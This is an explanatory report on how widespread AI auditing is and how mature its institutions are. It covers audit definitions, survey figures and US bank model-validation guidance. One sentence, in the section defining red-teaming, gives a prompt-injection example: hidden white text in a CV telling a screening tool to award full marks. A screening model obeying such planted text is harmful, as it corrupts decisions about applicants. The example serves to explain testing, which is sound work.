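# How Widespread AI Auditing Is and How Mature Its Institutions Are

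## What counts as an AI audit and what a mature audit system needs

An AI audit is a systematic examination of an AI system, or of the organisation running it, against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. The name and much of the method come from accounting, where an outside firm checks a company's books each year and gives an opinion. Employers now pay for audits of hiring software. The largest online platforms in the European Union must hire auditors every year, and academics and journalists have audited facial recognition and criminal-justice tools uninvited. In 2026 Illinois ordered yearly audits of large AI developers, and California passed rules for AI auditors.

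"AI audit" can also mean accountants using AI to audit ordinary company accounts, which causes confusion in the trade press. AB magazine's *Audit's not-so-secret agents* warns its accountant readers against mixing up the two, and finds the profession less ready to audit the AI its clients deploy than to use AI in its own audits.

Scholars agree that an audit needs criteria but disagree about whether it needs independence. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes AI auditing as systematic evaluation against predetermined criteria, regardless of who performs it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) includes independence in its definition. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) suggests that "evaluation" may be the better word when a product team checks its own product. That distinction has some merit, but it seems better to treat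 independence as a matter of degree, since banks and hospitals have long employed internal auditors and few people dispute their title.

### An audit and its neighbours

People have used the word "audit" for several kinds of examination that might find something wrong with an AI system, such as software that scores CVs out of 100 and forwards the top quarter to a recruiter.

An evaluation measures what an AI tool does. For example, an engineer might run a thousand old CVs through a CV-screening tool and report how often its shortlist matches the one that experienced recruiters drew up. The evaluation doesn't determine whether that match rate is good enough. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" in this broad way and keeps "verification" for confirming a particular claim, such as a vendor's statement that the tool ignores applicants' names.

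In a risk assessment, the employer asks what could go wrong before buying the tool and lists the possible harms with a precaution for each. For example, the tool might mark down people with career gaps or foreign degrees. Canada's federal government assesses its own automated decisions with a questionnaire that has, by Cen and Alur's count, 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation. In red-teaming, testers try to make the tool fail, perhaps by hiding white text on a white page that instructs it to award full marks, and report which attacks worked.

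An auditor starts from a written requirement, for example that no group's selection rate may fall below 80 percent of the highest group's rate. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and a screening tool forwards 60 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 30 and 20 percent, so the impact ratio is 20/30, or 0.67, and the auditor reports that the tool does not meet the requirement.

Even in this simple case, the auditor must judge whether the evidence is strong enough. If there are forty applicants, and 6 men and 4 women are forwarded, the ratio is still 0.67, but a gap at least that large would occur by chance more often than not. With four hundred applicants and the same proportions, it would occur by chance about three times in a hundred. For this reason, Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts with a presumption, for instance that the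 tool complies, and anyone who wants to overturn it bears the burden of proof. The threshold for overturning that presumption determines how often a compliant tool will fail the audit.

Certification adds a written statement from an outside body that a product or organisation meets a named standard. The best-known standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how a company should govern the AI it develops and deploys, so a vendor could hold a valid certificate and still sell a CV tool with a ratio of 0.67. Where a law sets the requirements, as the EU's AI Act does for hiring software, the procedure for showing that a product meets them is called a conformity assessment. Depending on the case, the maker or an outside body carries it out.

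### Who audits, and what they look at

In a first-party audit, as the term is usually used, the vendor audits its own CV tool. In a second-party audit, a contractor or customer with a stake in the result does the work. An employer who bought the tool, for example, might check whether the vendor has kept to the contract. In a third-party audit, the auditor is an outsider independent of both vendor and customer. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) defines the three terms in roughly this way, and ISO (2025), the international standards body, uses "first party" and "second party" the same way in its draft guidance on auditing.

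Other writers define these categories differently. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) counts a different team within the same company as a second party. Cen and Alur call a firm that the audited company hires an "external" auditor, and reserve "third-party" for auditors the company did not hire, including regulators, journalists and non-profits. Two careful authors can therefore label the same audit differently, for example when a vendor pays a consultancy to audit its CV tool.

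Payment alone doesn't determine whether an audit is independent, since financial auditors are also paid by the company they audit. More useful criteria are who chose the auditor, who set the scope and who controls publication. The hiring-software company HireVue hired a consultancy, ORCAA, to audit its product, and Raji and colleagues cite the conflicting accounts of that audit as an example of what can happen when the audited company manages publication. They also note that audits by journalists and academics are conventionally left out. Yet some of the most consequential findings came from these groups. According to Raji and colleagues, the US government's regular test of facial recognition began measuring differences between demographic groups only after outside researchers published the study *Gender Shades*.

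Audits differ in what they examine as well as in who conducts them. An audit of the model behind the CV tool examines how it scores test CVs. An audit of the deployed system also covers the software that extracts text from PDFs, the cut-off score the employer chose, and whether the recruiter looks at candidates below it. An audit of the organisation covers who approved the purchase, who reads complaints, and whether anyone repeats the tests when the vendor updates the model. A system can be unfair even if its model is fair, for example if the PDF software garbles a layout that applicants from one country prefer. Auditors do confuse these levels. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) found many documents that equated a model's accuracy with the performance of the whole system.

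Brundage and colleagues argue for auditing frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, as organisations. A model can cause harm without being released if the company uses it internally or someone steals it, and no test of a public product would show this.

### Common by what count?

We can measure how widespread AI auditing is by dividing the number of organisations that do audits by the number that might have done them. The result depends on what we choose to count as an audit and which organisations we include in the second number.

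An invented example shows how much the share of organisations that audit their AI depends on the definition of "audit". In a hypothetical country, 10,000 organisations use AI, 1,000 of them for high-risk purposes such as hiring or medicine, and 5 of them develop frontier models. The table gives the share of each group that "audits its AI" under three definitions.

| Denominator | Says it audits its AI | Judges its AI against written criteria and reports a conclusion | Has an independent outsider do so |
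|---|---|---|---|
| All users of AI (10,000) | 40% | 8% | 1% |
| High-risk users (1,000) | 60% | 30% | 6% |
| Frontier developers (5) | 100% | 80% | 20% |

Estimates of how many organisations in this country audit their AI can range from almost none to all, depending on what counts as an audit. For example, figures of 40 percent and 1 percent could both be correct.

Real definitions change the numerator in the same way. California's new laws apply only to a "covered AI audit", which Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. An academic's uninvited test of a chatbot seems to fall outside that definition. Brundage and colleagues require deep access to non-public information, which excludes most outside assessments so far. The denominator also depends on definitions. Their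 frontier includes any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the state of the art, so a company that stops improving its systems can drop out of the denominator.

Estimates of how widespread auditing is also depend on the unit counted and the age of the audits. A company that has audited one of its forty AI systems can truthfully answer yes to a survey question about whether it audits its AI. If five hundred employers use the same CV tool and its vendor commissions one audit, researchers could count one audit or five hundred audited employers. An audit from three years ago may describe a model that the vendor has since replaced.

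### Seven parts of a mature audit system

The number of audits does not show whether they are worth having, but fields where auditing is older can help in judging that. Raji and colleagues compared audit systems in finance, environmental protection, transport, health care and other fields, and identified five design features: how the system picks its targets and scope, how independent the auditors are, what access and legal protection they get, what professional standards bind them, and what has to happen after the audit. Two of these features are worth splitting, because a duty to undergo an audit differs from the criteria the auditor applies, and training auditors differs from overseeing them. The resulting seven parts are a duty or demand, agreed criteria, competent auditors, independence, access to evidence, oversight of auditors, and published findings with consequences.

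Financial auditing has all seven, so it is the natural comparison. It has also failed badly at times, and the US Congress rebuilt much of it in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

Publicly traded companies must hire an auditor every year, and lenders often demand the same of private ones. For AI developers, the nearest equivalent is the Illinois act of July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the act's yearly independent audit as the step beyond the laws of California and New York. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, the audit requirement applies to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the preceding year and begins on 1 January 2028, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation of the act and $3 million for later ones. When audits are voluntary, the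 organisations that get them are mostly those expecting to pass.

Accounting standards supply agreed criteria, so two firms auditing the same ledger should reach similar conclusions. Without such criteria, one auditor can pass the CV tool on accuracy while another fails it on its impact ratio, and neither has made a mistake. The vendor can then advertise the result it prefers. According to Raji and colleagues, the facial recognition company Clearview AI did something close to this when it claimed to be "100% accurate across all demographic groups" by a civil liberties group's method. The claim did not address the legal dispute over how the company had collected the faces.

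Accountants show their competence by passing examinations and holding licences. An auditor of the CV tool would need to know statistics, some employment law and enough engineering to read the logs. Brundage and colleagues expect that audits of frontier developers will sometimes need consortia, because one firm may lack the necessary range of expertise. Incompetence is hard to see from outside, because a poor report can follow the standard format and only a statistician would notice that its ratio is based on just forty applicants. The employer would keep relying on the report until a rejected applicant's lawyer hired a statistician to check it.

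Independence rules limit the conflict of interest that arises when a company pays its own auditor. The EU's Digital Services Act bars an auditor from serving the same platform for more than ten consecutive years, and Brundage and colleagues want disclosure of financial ties and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) extends the requirement to internal auditors, who should have no conflict of interest with the department they examine. Without independence, an auditor hoping for next year's contract might describe a result of 0.67 as "broadly in line with industry practice", or the client might publish only selected pages of an honest report.

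Every system in Raji and colleagues' comparison gives auditors some access to confidential information, either by letting them enter a site or by letting them read the accounts. AI auditors have mostly lacked such access. *Audit Cards* (2025), drawing on interviews with ten experts, found that outsiders' access to proprietary models was voluntary, though the Illinois act will set access requirements for the audits it mandates. Cen and Alur argue that auditors need at least black-box access, which lets them submit inputs of their choice and see the outputs, but concede that this cannot reveal a developer's intentions or whether the developer follows good practice. Without access, an auditor can correctly calculate a ratio from scores the vendor selected, but nobody outside the vendor can tell whether those scores reflect the tool in use.

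A mature audit system also needs oversight of the auditors themselves. Without it, a firm that passes every client wins business from firms that do not. Buyers cannot tell the two apart, so careful firms spend more on audits without earning more. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board oversees financial auditors in the United States, and the Financial Reporting Council does so in the United Kingdom. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI, with power to revoke accreditation. California has chosen a public register, due by January 2029, after which unregistered people may not sell or conduct covered audits. According to CalMatters' digest of the bill, individuals will also be able to report misconduct through the register.

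Last, a financial auditor's opinion on a listed company is public, and a bad one can deter lenders and investors. Diakopoulos notes that audits in general produce information and leave it to others to act. A failed AI audit attracts little notice. For example, the report on a CV-scoring tool may record a ratio of 0.67 but stay confidential under a non-disclosure agreement, while the tool remains in use.

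Counting how many of these parts are in place would be a poor measure of maturity, because one missing part can undermine the rest. A system with six of the seven achieves little if auditors lack access. The comparison with financial auditing is also limited, because a company's accounts describe a year that has closed, whereas an AI system keeps changing. Brundage and colleagues think an audit's conclusion could become misleading within days or weeks, so they want findings to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them stop holding.

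### Two claims to test

People who write about AI auditing often claim both that it is already common and that the practice has grown faster than the standards and expertise behind it.

Many sources support the second view, though some of them have an interest in it. Accountancy Age's *UK moves to regulate AI audit 'wild west' with first global standard* (2025) reports that hundreds of British firms offer AI assurance, many of them AI developers themselves. The phrase "wild west" comes from a director of BSI, which publishes standards and so has an interest in demand for them. DSIT, the British government's science department, lists quality, skills and access to information among the market's problems in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*. The Business Software Alliance, whose industry would face the audits, opposed California's bills, arguing partly that national and international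 standards were still developing. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, complains that the statute describes a profession that does not exist.

If Bramwell is right that Illinois has ordered audits that nobody is yet qualified to perform, however, the law there has developed faster than auditing practice.

The two claims are also hard to support with the same definition of an audit. If every internal check counts, auditing is easily common, but it is unsurprising that much of it lacks standards, because the definition includes work that never had any. If only independent audits against written criteria count, auditing may turn out to be rare, though the second claim becomes a serious criticism of auditors who have criteria but may still lack the training, access or supervision to apply them well.

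## What surveys say about how many organisations audit their AI

Nobody keeps a register of AI audits across the economy, so most published claims about how common they are come from surveys. Typically, a company that sells software, certification or advice hires a polling firm, which sends a questionnaire to people with suitable job titles and screens out those whose employers are too small. A few hundred people answer, and the sponsor issues a press release that leads with the most striking percentage.

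Suppose one of those people runs recruitment at a company that uses a CV-screening tool, and has to say on the questionnaire whether her organisation audits its AI. She ticks yes because she remembers that the vendor once sent a PDF with "bias audit" on the cover. Her colleague in IT, who never saw the PDF, would have ticked no. The pollster doesn't ask who did the audit, when, against what requirement or on how many of the company's systems, and nobody asks to see the report.

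Most questionnaires ask about governance or readiness rather than whether a company has been audited. Governance means the policies, named people and controls through which a company manages its AI, such as a rule that the head of HR must approve any change to a CV-screening tool's cut-off score. Readiness means that the company would pass an audit tomorrow. A company can have both without ever having been audited, and one that failed an audit last month should still be counted as audited, even though it wasn't ready.

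### Surveys that ask about actual audits

Few surveys ask whether anyone audits AI, except in industries such as hospitals and banking. None of the surveys below asks the full question of whether anyone, inside or outside the organisation, audited an AI system against written criteria in the past year.

KPMG's *2026 Nordic Internal Audit Survey* (2026) comes closest to measuring how many organisations audit their AI. The firm surveyed 47 heads of internal audit in five countries, most of them at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. About 18 of the 47, or 38 percent, said that they currently audit AI or machine learning. With so few respondents, even a random sample would leave a range of roughly 24 to 52 percent. "Currently auditing" could also mean anything from a full test of a credit-scoring model to a check that somebody has written an AI policy.

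KPMG also reports that 40 percent of departments plan AI audits, compared with 66 percent that plan cybersecurity audits. The published figures don't show how many of the departments planning AI audits already do them. If most do, the practice is barely spreading, but if none do, the share auditing AI could soon reach 78 percent.

The same respondents' answers give some support to the view that organisations have started auditing AI before developing enough expertise. Only 17 percent, or 8 of the 47, called their department well prepared to audit emerging technologies, so at least ten of the 18 departments that audit AI do not consider themselves well prepared. When they lack expertise in an area, 74 percent would bring in outside specialists to work with them, a service that KPMG and its competitors sell.

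A better-known count comes from a yearly report on data breaches that IBM sponsors. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, does the fieldwork at organisations that have suffered a breach. The 2025 edition put the share performing "regular audits for unsanctioned AI" at 34 percent (IBM, 2025). These audits look for AI tools that staff use without permission, such as a personal chatbot account into which a recruiter pastes CVs. They don't check whether the company's approved CV tool treats applicants fairly.

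It is also unclear what the 34 percent is a share of. IBM's announcement applies it to organisations that already had an AI governance policy, which made up 37 percent of the sample. On that reading, only about 13 percent of all the organisations did these audits (0.34 × 0.37 = 0.126). But ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop* quotes a different sentence from the same IBM report, according to which nearly two-thirds of all breached organisations did no regular audits "on their AI models". On that reading, the share is about a third of the whole sample, and the activity is auditing models rather than searching for unapproved software. IBM's wording can therefore support either figure and either description of the audits.

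The 2026 edition found that 29 percent of 602 breached organisations audited for unsanctioned AI, according to *Policy without control* (2026), an account of the report by the trade publication ComplexDiscovery. The five-point drop may not reflect a real decline. Even between two random samples of about 600, chance would usually produce drops of up to about five points, and Ponemon's samples are not random. Ponemon surveys different organisations each year and says its method favours those with more mature security programmes.

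The professional bodies for internal auditors could in principle provide better counts, since they survey the people who draw up audit plans. For the Internal Audit Foundation's *2026 North American Pulse of Internal Audit* (2026), heads of internal audit said in late 2025 what percentage of next year's plan they expected to give to each of 14 areas. Cybersecurity gets 9 percent and other IT 8 percent, but AI isn't on the list. An audit of the CV tool might be counted under IT, compliance or operations, and can't be separated from the totals.

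The Chartered IIA's *Risk in Focus 2026/27*, a survey of 797 senior internal auditors in the UK and the rest of Europe, groups AI with digital disruption and other new technologies. Out of 16 risks, that category ranks second for importance, eighth for the time auditors spend on it and twelfth for how adequately they think they cover it. It ranks first for planned increases in coverage. The rankings suggest that auditors think they do too little, but they can't be used to work out what share of organisations audit their AI.

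### Two polls that seem to contradict each other

The most quoted figures of 2026 come from polls about readiness for AI audits. Schellman (2026) announced in July that 74 percent of respondents believed their organisation could pass an AI compliance audit. A few months earlier, Grant Thornton's *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026) found that 78 percent lacked strong confidence that they could pass one. These results could both be correct, because respondents can believe their organisation would pass without being strongly confident of it.

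| | Schellman | Grant Thornton |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the question | Passing an AI compliance audit today | Passing an independent AI governance audit within 90 days |
| Headline | 74% believe they could | 78% lack strong confidence |
| Respondents | 525 US professionals who evaluate, deploy, secure or govern AI | 950 US senior leaders, about three-quarters of them in operations or finance |
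| Employers | At least 500 staff and $100 million in revenue | Ten industries, 100 respondents from each except banking (50) |
| Fieldwork | 13 April to 11 May 2026 | 23 February to 18 March 2026 |
| What the sponsor sells | Certification and other compliance audits | Tax and advisory services |

Chance in who was surveyed is the simplest explanation to check. For a random sample, the usual 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who gave a particular answer and n is the number of respondents. For Schellman, p is 0.74 and n is 525, so the margin is 1.96 × √(0.1924/525) = 0.0375, or just under 4 percentage points. For Grant Thornton, p is 0.78 and n is 950, so the margin is 1.96 × √(0.1716/950) = 0.0263, or just under 3 points.

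If 78 percent lack strong confidence, 22 percent have it, which is 52 points below the other poll's 74 percent. The margin of error on the difference between two separate samples is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, here √(3.75² + 2.63²), or about 4.6 points, and the gap is eleven times that. Neither sample was random, Schellman did not weight its results, and Grant Thornton took as many people from private equity as from manufacturing, so the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. Chance is still not a believable explanation for a gap of 52 points.

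The wording explains much more. Suppose both sponsors had polled the same 100 people, and 22 were very confident of passing, 52 fairly confident and 26 not confident. Schellman could add the first two groups and report that 74 percent believe they could pass. Grant Thornton could add the last two and report that 78 percent lack strong confidence. Both figures would include the 52 fairly confident people. I made up these numbers to fit the two results, and neither sponsor's announcement prints the question as respondents saw it, but the results don't contradict each other.

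A real poll shows how much the choice of cut-off matters. ISACA (2026), a professional body for IT auditors and security staff, asked 681 such professionals in Europe how confident they were in their organisation's ability to investigate and explain a serious AI incident. It found that 42 percent were confident, but only 11 percent were completely confident. A writer could accurately report either that 42 percent are confident or that 89 percent are not completely confident.

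The wording of Grant Thornton's finding also changed as it spread. In the report, 78 percent lack "strong confidence". In the press release from Grant Thornton (2026), they lack "full confidence", which is a weaker claim because someone can be strongly confident without being fully confident. Global Legal Post's *Majority of US business leaders not confident they could pass AI audit* (2026) made the finding stronger by describing almost eight in ten leaders as "unsure whether they could pass", since someone who is fairly confident of passing would not usually say they were unsure.

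The respondents also differed. Schellman's respondents work on AI governance or close to it, so many were assessing their own work. Most of Grant Thornton's run operations or finance and may never have seen the AI inventory. In the Grant Thornton poll, only 7 percent of respondents whose companies were still piloting AI were very confident, compared with 74 percent of those whose companies had fully integrated it. A sample with more companies at the later stage would have produced a much higher total, and Schellman's minimum company size may have favoured such companies.

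Both sponsors profit from the idea that companies are underprepared. Schellman certifies companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, and Grant Thornton's advisory arm helps companies build governance. These interests probably affect which number each sponsor puts in the headline, though that doesn't mean either altered an answer. They may also explain why both sponsors concluded that clients need help, even though one found high confidence and the other found low confidence.

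Neither poll involved an audit. Grant Thornton says in its fine print that it uses the word "in a conceptual sense only". Its report nevertheless states that companies with fully integrated AI are ten times more likely to pass an independent audit, when the poll found only that they are ten times more likely to be very confident of passing. Schellman's results give a reason to doubt such confidence. Only 57 percent of its respondents reported a formal AI governance policy, so at least 17 percent of the sample believed they could pass a compliance audit without one, though an auditor would probably ask for it.

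### How 27 percent and 93 percent get misread

In a survey that Schellman publicised, 74 percent of enterprises said they were audit-ready for AI, and 27 percent described their governance programme as fully mature. Both figures are self-assessments that nobody checked. Schellman nevertheless headed its press release with the claim that "Only 27% Actually Are" audit-ready. The accounting press picked this up, and *74% of Enterprises Say They Are Audit-Ready for AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) repeated it almost word for word.

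A programme can also pass an audit without being fully mature, and a company that thinks its programme is mature may fail one. Schellman's *Enterprise Reality* (2026), an article published the same day, rightly acknowledges that confidence and maturity "are not the same thing", but maturity is also different from readiness for an audit. To find out what share of companies are ready, somebody would have to audit a sample of them and count the passes.

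The other misreading confuses using AI to audit with auditing AI. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, reported that 93 percent of audit leaders make some use of AI, which does not mean that 93 percent of audit departments audit AI. The figure would include an auditor who used a chatbot to tidy up a report on warehouse stock. Departments mostly use AI for office work. In an August release, Gartner (2026) found that 60 percent used it to draft audit issues, ratings or reports, and 30 percent used it for audit testing.

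In the KPMG survey, 87 percent of respondents used AI in their audit work and 38 percent audited AI. The same people answered both questions, so mistaking the first figure for the second would more than double the apparent rate of AI auditing.

The size of the Gartner sample is also uncertain. Gartner describes a webinar poll of 161 chief audit executives. *Audit teams' AI use common but most lack strategy* (Santhebennur, 2026) gives the same 93 percent, and the same 38 percent with an AI strategy, for a poll of 743 audit professionals. Either way, the respondents were attending a webinar, and if it was about AI, they were probably keener on AI than most.

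### Governance polls and official statistics

Polls on AI governance are easier to find than polls on AI auditing, and some have larger samples. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) reports that 38 percent of organisations had a formal, comprehensive AI policy, up from 28 percent in 2025. Another 30 percent had a limited policy, and 25 percent had none. The announcement gives no figure for audits, although many of ISACA's members are auditors and ISACA sells a credential in AI auditing.

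ISACA asked IT auditors, security staff and privacy specialists how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, and 56 percent did not know. Another question found that 39 percent did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting one down. That so many specialists couldn't answer these questions is a reason to be cautious when a finance director answers for a whole company on whether it audits its AI.

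AuditBoard, a company that sells audit software and now trades as Optro, has published two relevant polls. FF News' *AuditBoard Research Finds Only 25 Percent of Businesses Have Fully Implemented AI* covers the larger one, which surveyed more than 400 risk and audit professionals in four countries. A quarter had a fully implemented AI governance programme. Although 92 percent were confident that they could see how their suppliers use AI, only two-thirds carried out formal, AI-specific risk assessments of those suppliers. At least a quarter of the sample was therefore confident without carrying out such an assessment, which is another reason to discount confidence figures. The two-thirds figure also does not measure auditing, because a risk assessment is not an audit.

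The company's other poll covered internal audit leaders. Chambers (2025), in *Top takeaways from 2026 Focus on the Future*, reports that 28 percent were confident in their team's ability to audit AI risks effectively, and that 63 percent of organisations had not defined a formal risk appetite or governance framework for AI. The second figure matters because internal auditors often take their criteria from the company's own framework.

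Official statistics have much better samples, but they mostly measure AI use. DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* (2026) surveyed 3,500 British businesses with at least five employees by telephone between February and May 2025, and weighted the answers to match the economy by business size and sector. It found that 16 percent used AI. The headline finding closest to auditing is that 84 percent of the AI users reported at least some human input or checking of what the AI produced. This is a check on individual outputs, which can miss a pattern across them. For example, a recruiter might read a chatbot's rejection letters before sending them every day for a year without noticing that the shortlist favours men.

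### What the figures can and cannot bound

A business can't audit AI it doesn't use, so the official figures imply that no more than about 16 percent of British businesses with five or more staff could have audited their own AI in early 2025. This limit leaves out tools that staff used without telling anyone, which DSIT's interviewers could not detect. It has also risen since. Britain's statistics office, the ONS (2026), found that the share of businesses with ten or more employees using AI almost tripled between late 2023 and June 2026. When use grows that fast, the number of businesses auditing their AI can rise even as the share of AI users that do so falls. For example, if the number of users triples while the number that audit doubles, the share drops by a third.

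The KPMG result suggests that between a quarter and a half of large organisations with an internal audit department do some auditing of AI. I lean towards the lower end for large organisations in general, because many have no such department and because auditors interested in AI are more likely to answer a survey about it. But the true figure could be higher, because a risk or data science team may audit AI without the head of internal audit counting it.

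None of these surveys establishes a minimum or maximum for how many organisations have their AI audited by independent outsiders. The readiness polls can't set either limit, because a confident company may never have been audited and a worried one may have just received a bad audit report. The governance polls don't help much either, because an outside auditor can check an employer's CV tool against the law even if the employer has no AI policy. The number of firms that sell audits is also a weak guide, because a firm may offer audits but have few customers for them.

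A better survey would ask how many AI systems the organisation uses for decisions about people, how many of those were examined against written requirements in the past twelve months by someone outside the responsible team, who examined them, and whether a written report exists. Many respondents would have to look into this before they could answer.

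## Reviews that organisations carry out on their own AI

An organisation's own staff probably carry out most AI audits. They already have access to the systems, and the company doesn't have to reveal confidential information to outsiders. They rarely publish their findings, which is one reason these audits are hard to count in surveys. Banking, healthcare and government are easier to observe than most sectors. US bank supervisors publish their guidance on testing models, US hospitals report what they test in a national survey, and some governments publish lists of their AI systems.

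### An internal audit, step by step

Suppose the internal auditor of a large retailer has three months to review the company's AI. Internal auditors usually report to a committee of the board, so that a manager whose project they criticise can't cancel the audit. She begins with an inventory of the company's AI systems, which records the purpose, owner, supplier and current version of each. IT, HR and the purchasing department send her 25 entries.

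She has time to examine perhaps three of them properly, so she ranks them by what would happen if each went wrong. A program that forecasts umbrella sales can leave the shops with excess stock. The CV-screening tool can turn away thousands of applicants who never learn why, so it goes near the top. She gives less weight to how advanced the software is. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the US, takes the same view in a framework for its examiners. The OCC (2026) notes that a simple rules-based program with permission to start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting.

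Next she takes her criteria from the retailer's hiring policy, which requires an impact ratio of at least 0.8 and a new test each time the vendor updates the tool. For evidence, she collects the contract, the cut-off score, applicants' complaints and six months of scores. She takes the scores straight from the system because a spreadsheet from HR might leave out a bad month. Then she recalculates the selection rates herself, submits pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, and compares the dates of the vendor's updates with those of HR's tests.

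A useful finding states the rule, what happened, why, and who will fix it by when. Here the vendor updated the tool in March and June, and HR didn't retest it either time because the notices went to the mailbox of someone who had left. HR agrees to redirect the notices and run the test by September. In October the auditor asks to see the test results, but HR may just email her that the matter is closed. If she accepts that, her department can tell the board that managers have resolved nearly all its findings, even though the tool is still in use and hasn't been retested.

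If a system is missing from the inventory, the auditor never learns that it exists, so the audit report can't mention it. Other problems do appear in the report, such as a company having no AI policy for the auditor to judge against, or a vendor refusing to release the scores.

### When the inventory is incomplete

Inventories predictably miss some systems, such as an AI feature that a supplier adds to software the company bought years ago, a tool that a marketing team pays for on a credit card, or a chatbot that a recruiter uses through a personal account. These systems are also the least likely to have been checked before, so an auditor who selects from the inventory is choosing among the better-run ones.

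She can test how complete the inventory is. Say she searches payment records and finds 20 AI tools, of which 12 are on the inventory, or 60 percent. If the inventory includes the same share of all the retailer's AI systems, the 25 it lists imply a total of about 42 (25/0.6), with 17 missing. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. The method assumes that the inventory and the payment records miss tools independently, but free tools appear in neither, so the real number is probably higher.

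Suppose that 2 of the 25 listed systems break company policy, and 7 of the 17 unlisted ones do. Even a flawless audit of every listed system would find a failure rate of 8 percent, when the true rate is 9 in 42, or 21 percent.

### Model validation in banks

US banks have long carried out model validation, which is close to an internal AI audit. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into estimates. A machine-learning credit score fits that definition. The third federal bank supervisor, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), adopted the guidance in 2017.

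The guidance was never a statute and used the word "should", but supervisors treated it as a statement of what they expected. The OCC also wrote a handbook on the subject for its examiners, who inspect banks from the inside.

Validators could be bank employees, but they generally were not supposed to be the model's developers or users, or to have a stake in whether it passed. Developers could run some of the tests if an independent person reviewed that work and ran more tests. The Federal Reserve and OCC called the aim "effective challenge" and said that it depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator has the wrong incentives if their bonus rises with the number of loans, lacks competence if they can't follow the mathematics, and lacks influence if their memos go to someone with no power to stop the model.

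The validator's work has three parts. For a model that predicts which borrowers will default on a personal loan, the first is to examine the design, asking for example whether the developers trained it on borrowers from an economic boom and whether a tiny change in income changes the score sharply. The second is ongoing monitoring, in which the validator checks that the data still arrive correctly, compares the scores with those of another model, and counts how often loan officers override the original model's scores. A high rate of overrides often means that the model needs rebuilding.

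The last part of validation compares the model's predictions with what happened. If the model gave each of 2,000 borrowers a 3 percent chance of default, the bank should expect about 60 defaults. If borrowers default independently, the standard deviation is √(2,000 × 0.03 × 0.97), or 7.6, and the number should fall between 45 and 75 about 95 percent of the time. The real range is wider, because a single event such as a factory closure can cause many borrowers to default at once. If 82 default, the validator has to work out whether the developers left something out or the bank was unlucky.

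The 2011 guidance called for banks to stop using any model in which they found serious faults, or to restrict it tightly, until the faults were fixed. It also called for them to review every model at least once a year, including those bought from vendors. Few other industries had anything as specific.

But validation mainly protects the bank. A model can correctly predict a total of 60 defaults while overstating the risk for women and understating it for men, and a back-test on the total wouldn't reveal this.

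### What supervisors changed in 2026

In April 2026 the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation, but drops the yearly review and lets timing vary with the model. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It says that failure to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism", though supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

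The definition of model risk has narrowed too. In 2011 it covered any adverse consequences of wrong or misused models, including damage to a bank's reputation. It now covers only adverse financial consequences.

The new guidance covers conventional machine learning, but its biggest omissions are generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself. The agencies excluded both because they are new and changing quickly. This is partly reasonable, because a validator can compare a loan model's forecast with the number of defaults a year later but can't check a chatbot's answer to a customer that way. But the exclusion left banks with detailed advice on testing their loan formulas and little on testing their newest systems, beyond an instruction to decide through their own governance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) promised a request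 for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future".

The OCC partly filled the gap in November with its examiner framework for what it now calls "Super Intelligence", a term from a presidential order that here means AI, including ordinary AI. The framework has sixteen components, including testing, vendor risk, and a section on internal audit and independent challenge. Almost every sentence about banks describes what they "may" or "could" do. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework creates no enforceable standards, and the independence and frequency of checks can vary with how the AI is used.

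Examiners have meanwhile lost some of their power to make banks fix problems. Their usual tool is a "matter requiring attention", a formal criticism that a bank must address. Under an OCC and FDIC rule that took effect on 2 November, they can issue one only for a violation of banking law or for an imprudent practice. The practice must also have materially harmed the bank's finances, be one that could reasonably be expected to do so, or put the deposit insurance fund at material risk. If an examiner finds that a bank never tested the chatbot that handles customers' disputes, and this lapse doesn't meet the rule's standard, the examiner can offer only an informal observation, which management doesn't have to take to the board.

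The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) defends the change as a way to put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation. That is reasonable for a missing signature but less so for model validation, because an outsider can hardly tell whether a bank validated a model without the documentation. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has asked regulators to scrap such limits on examiners, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI risks.

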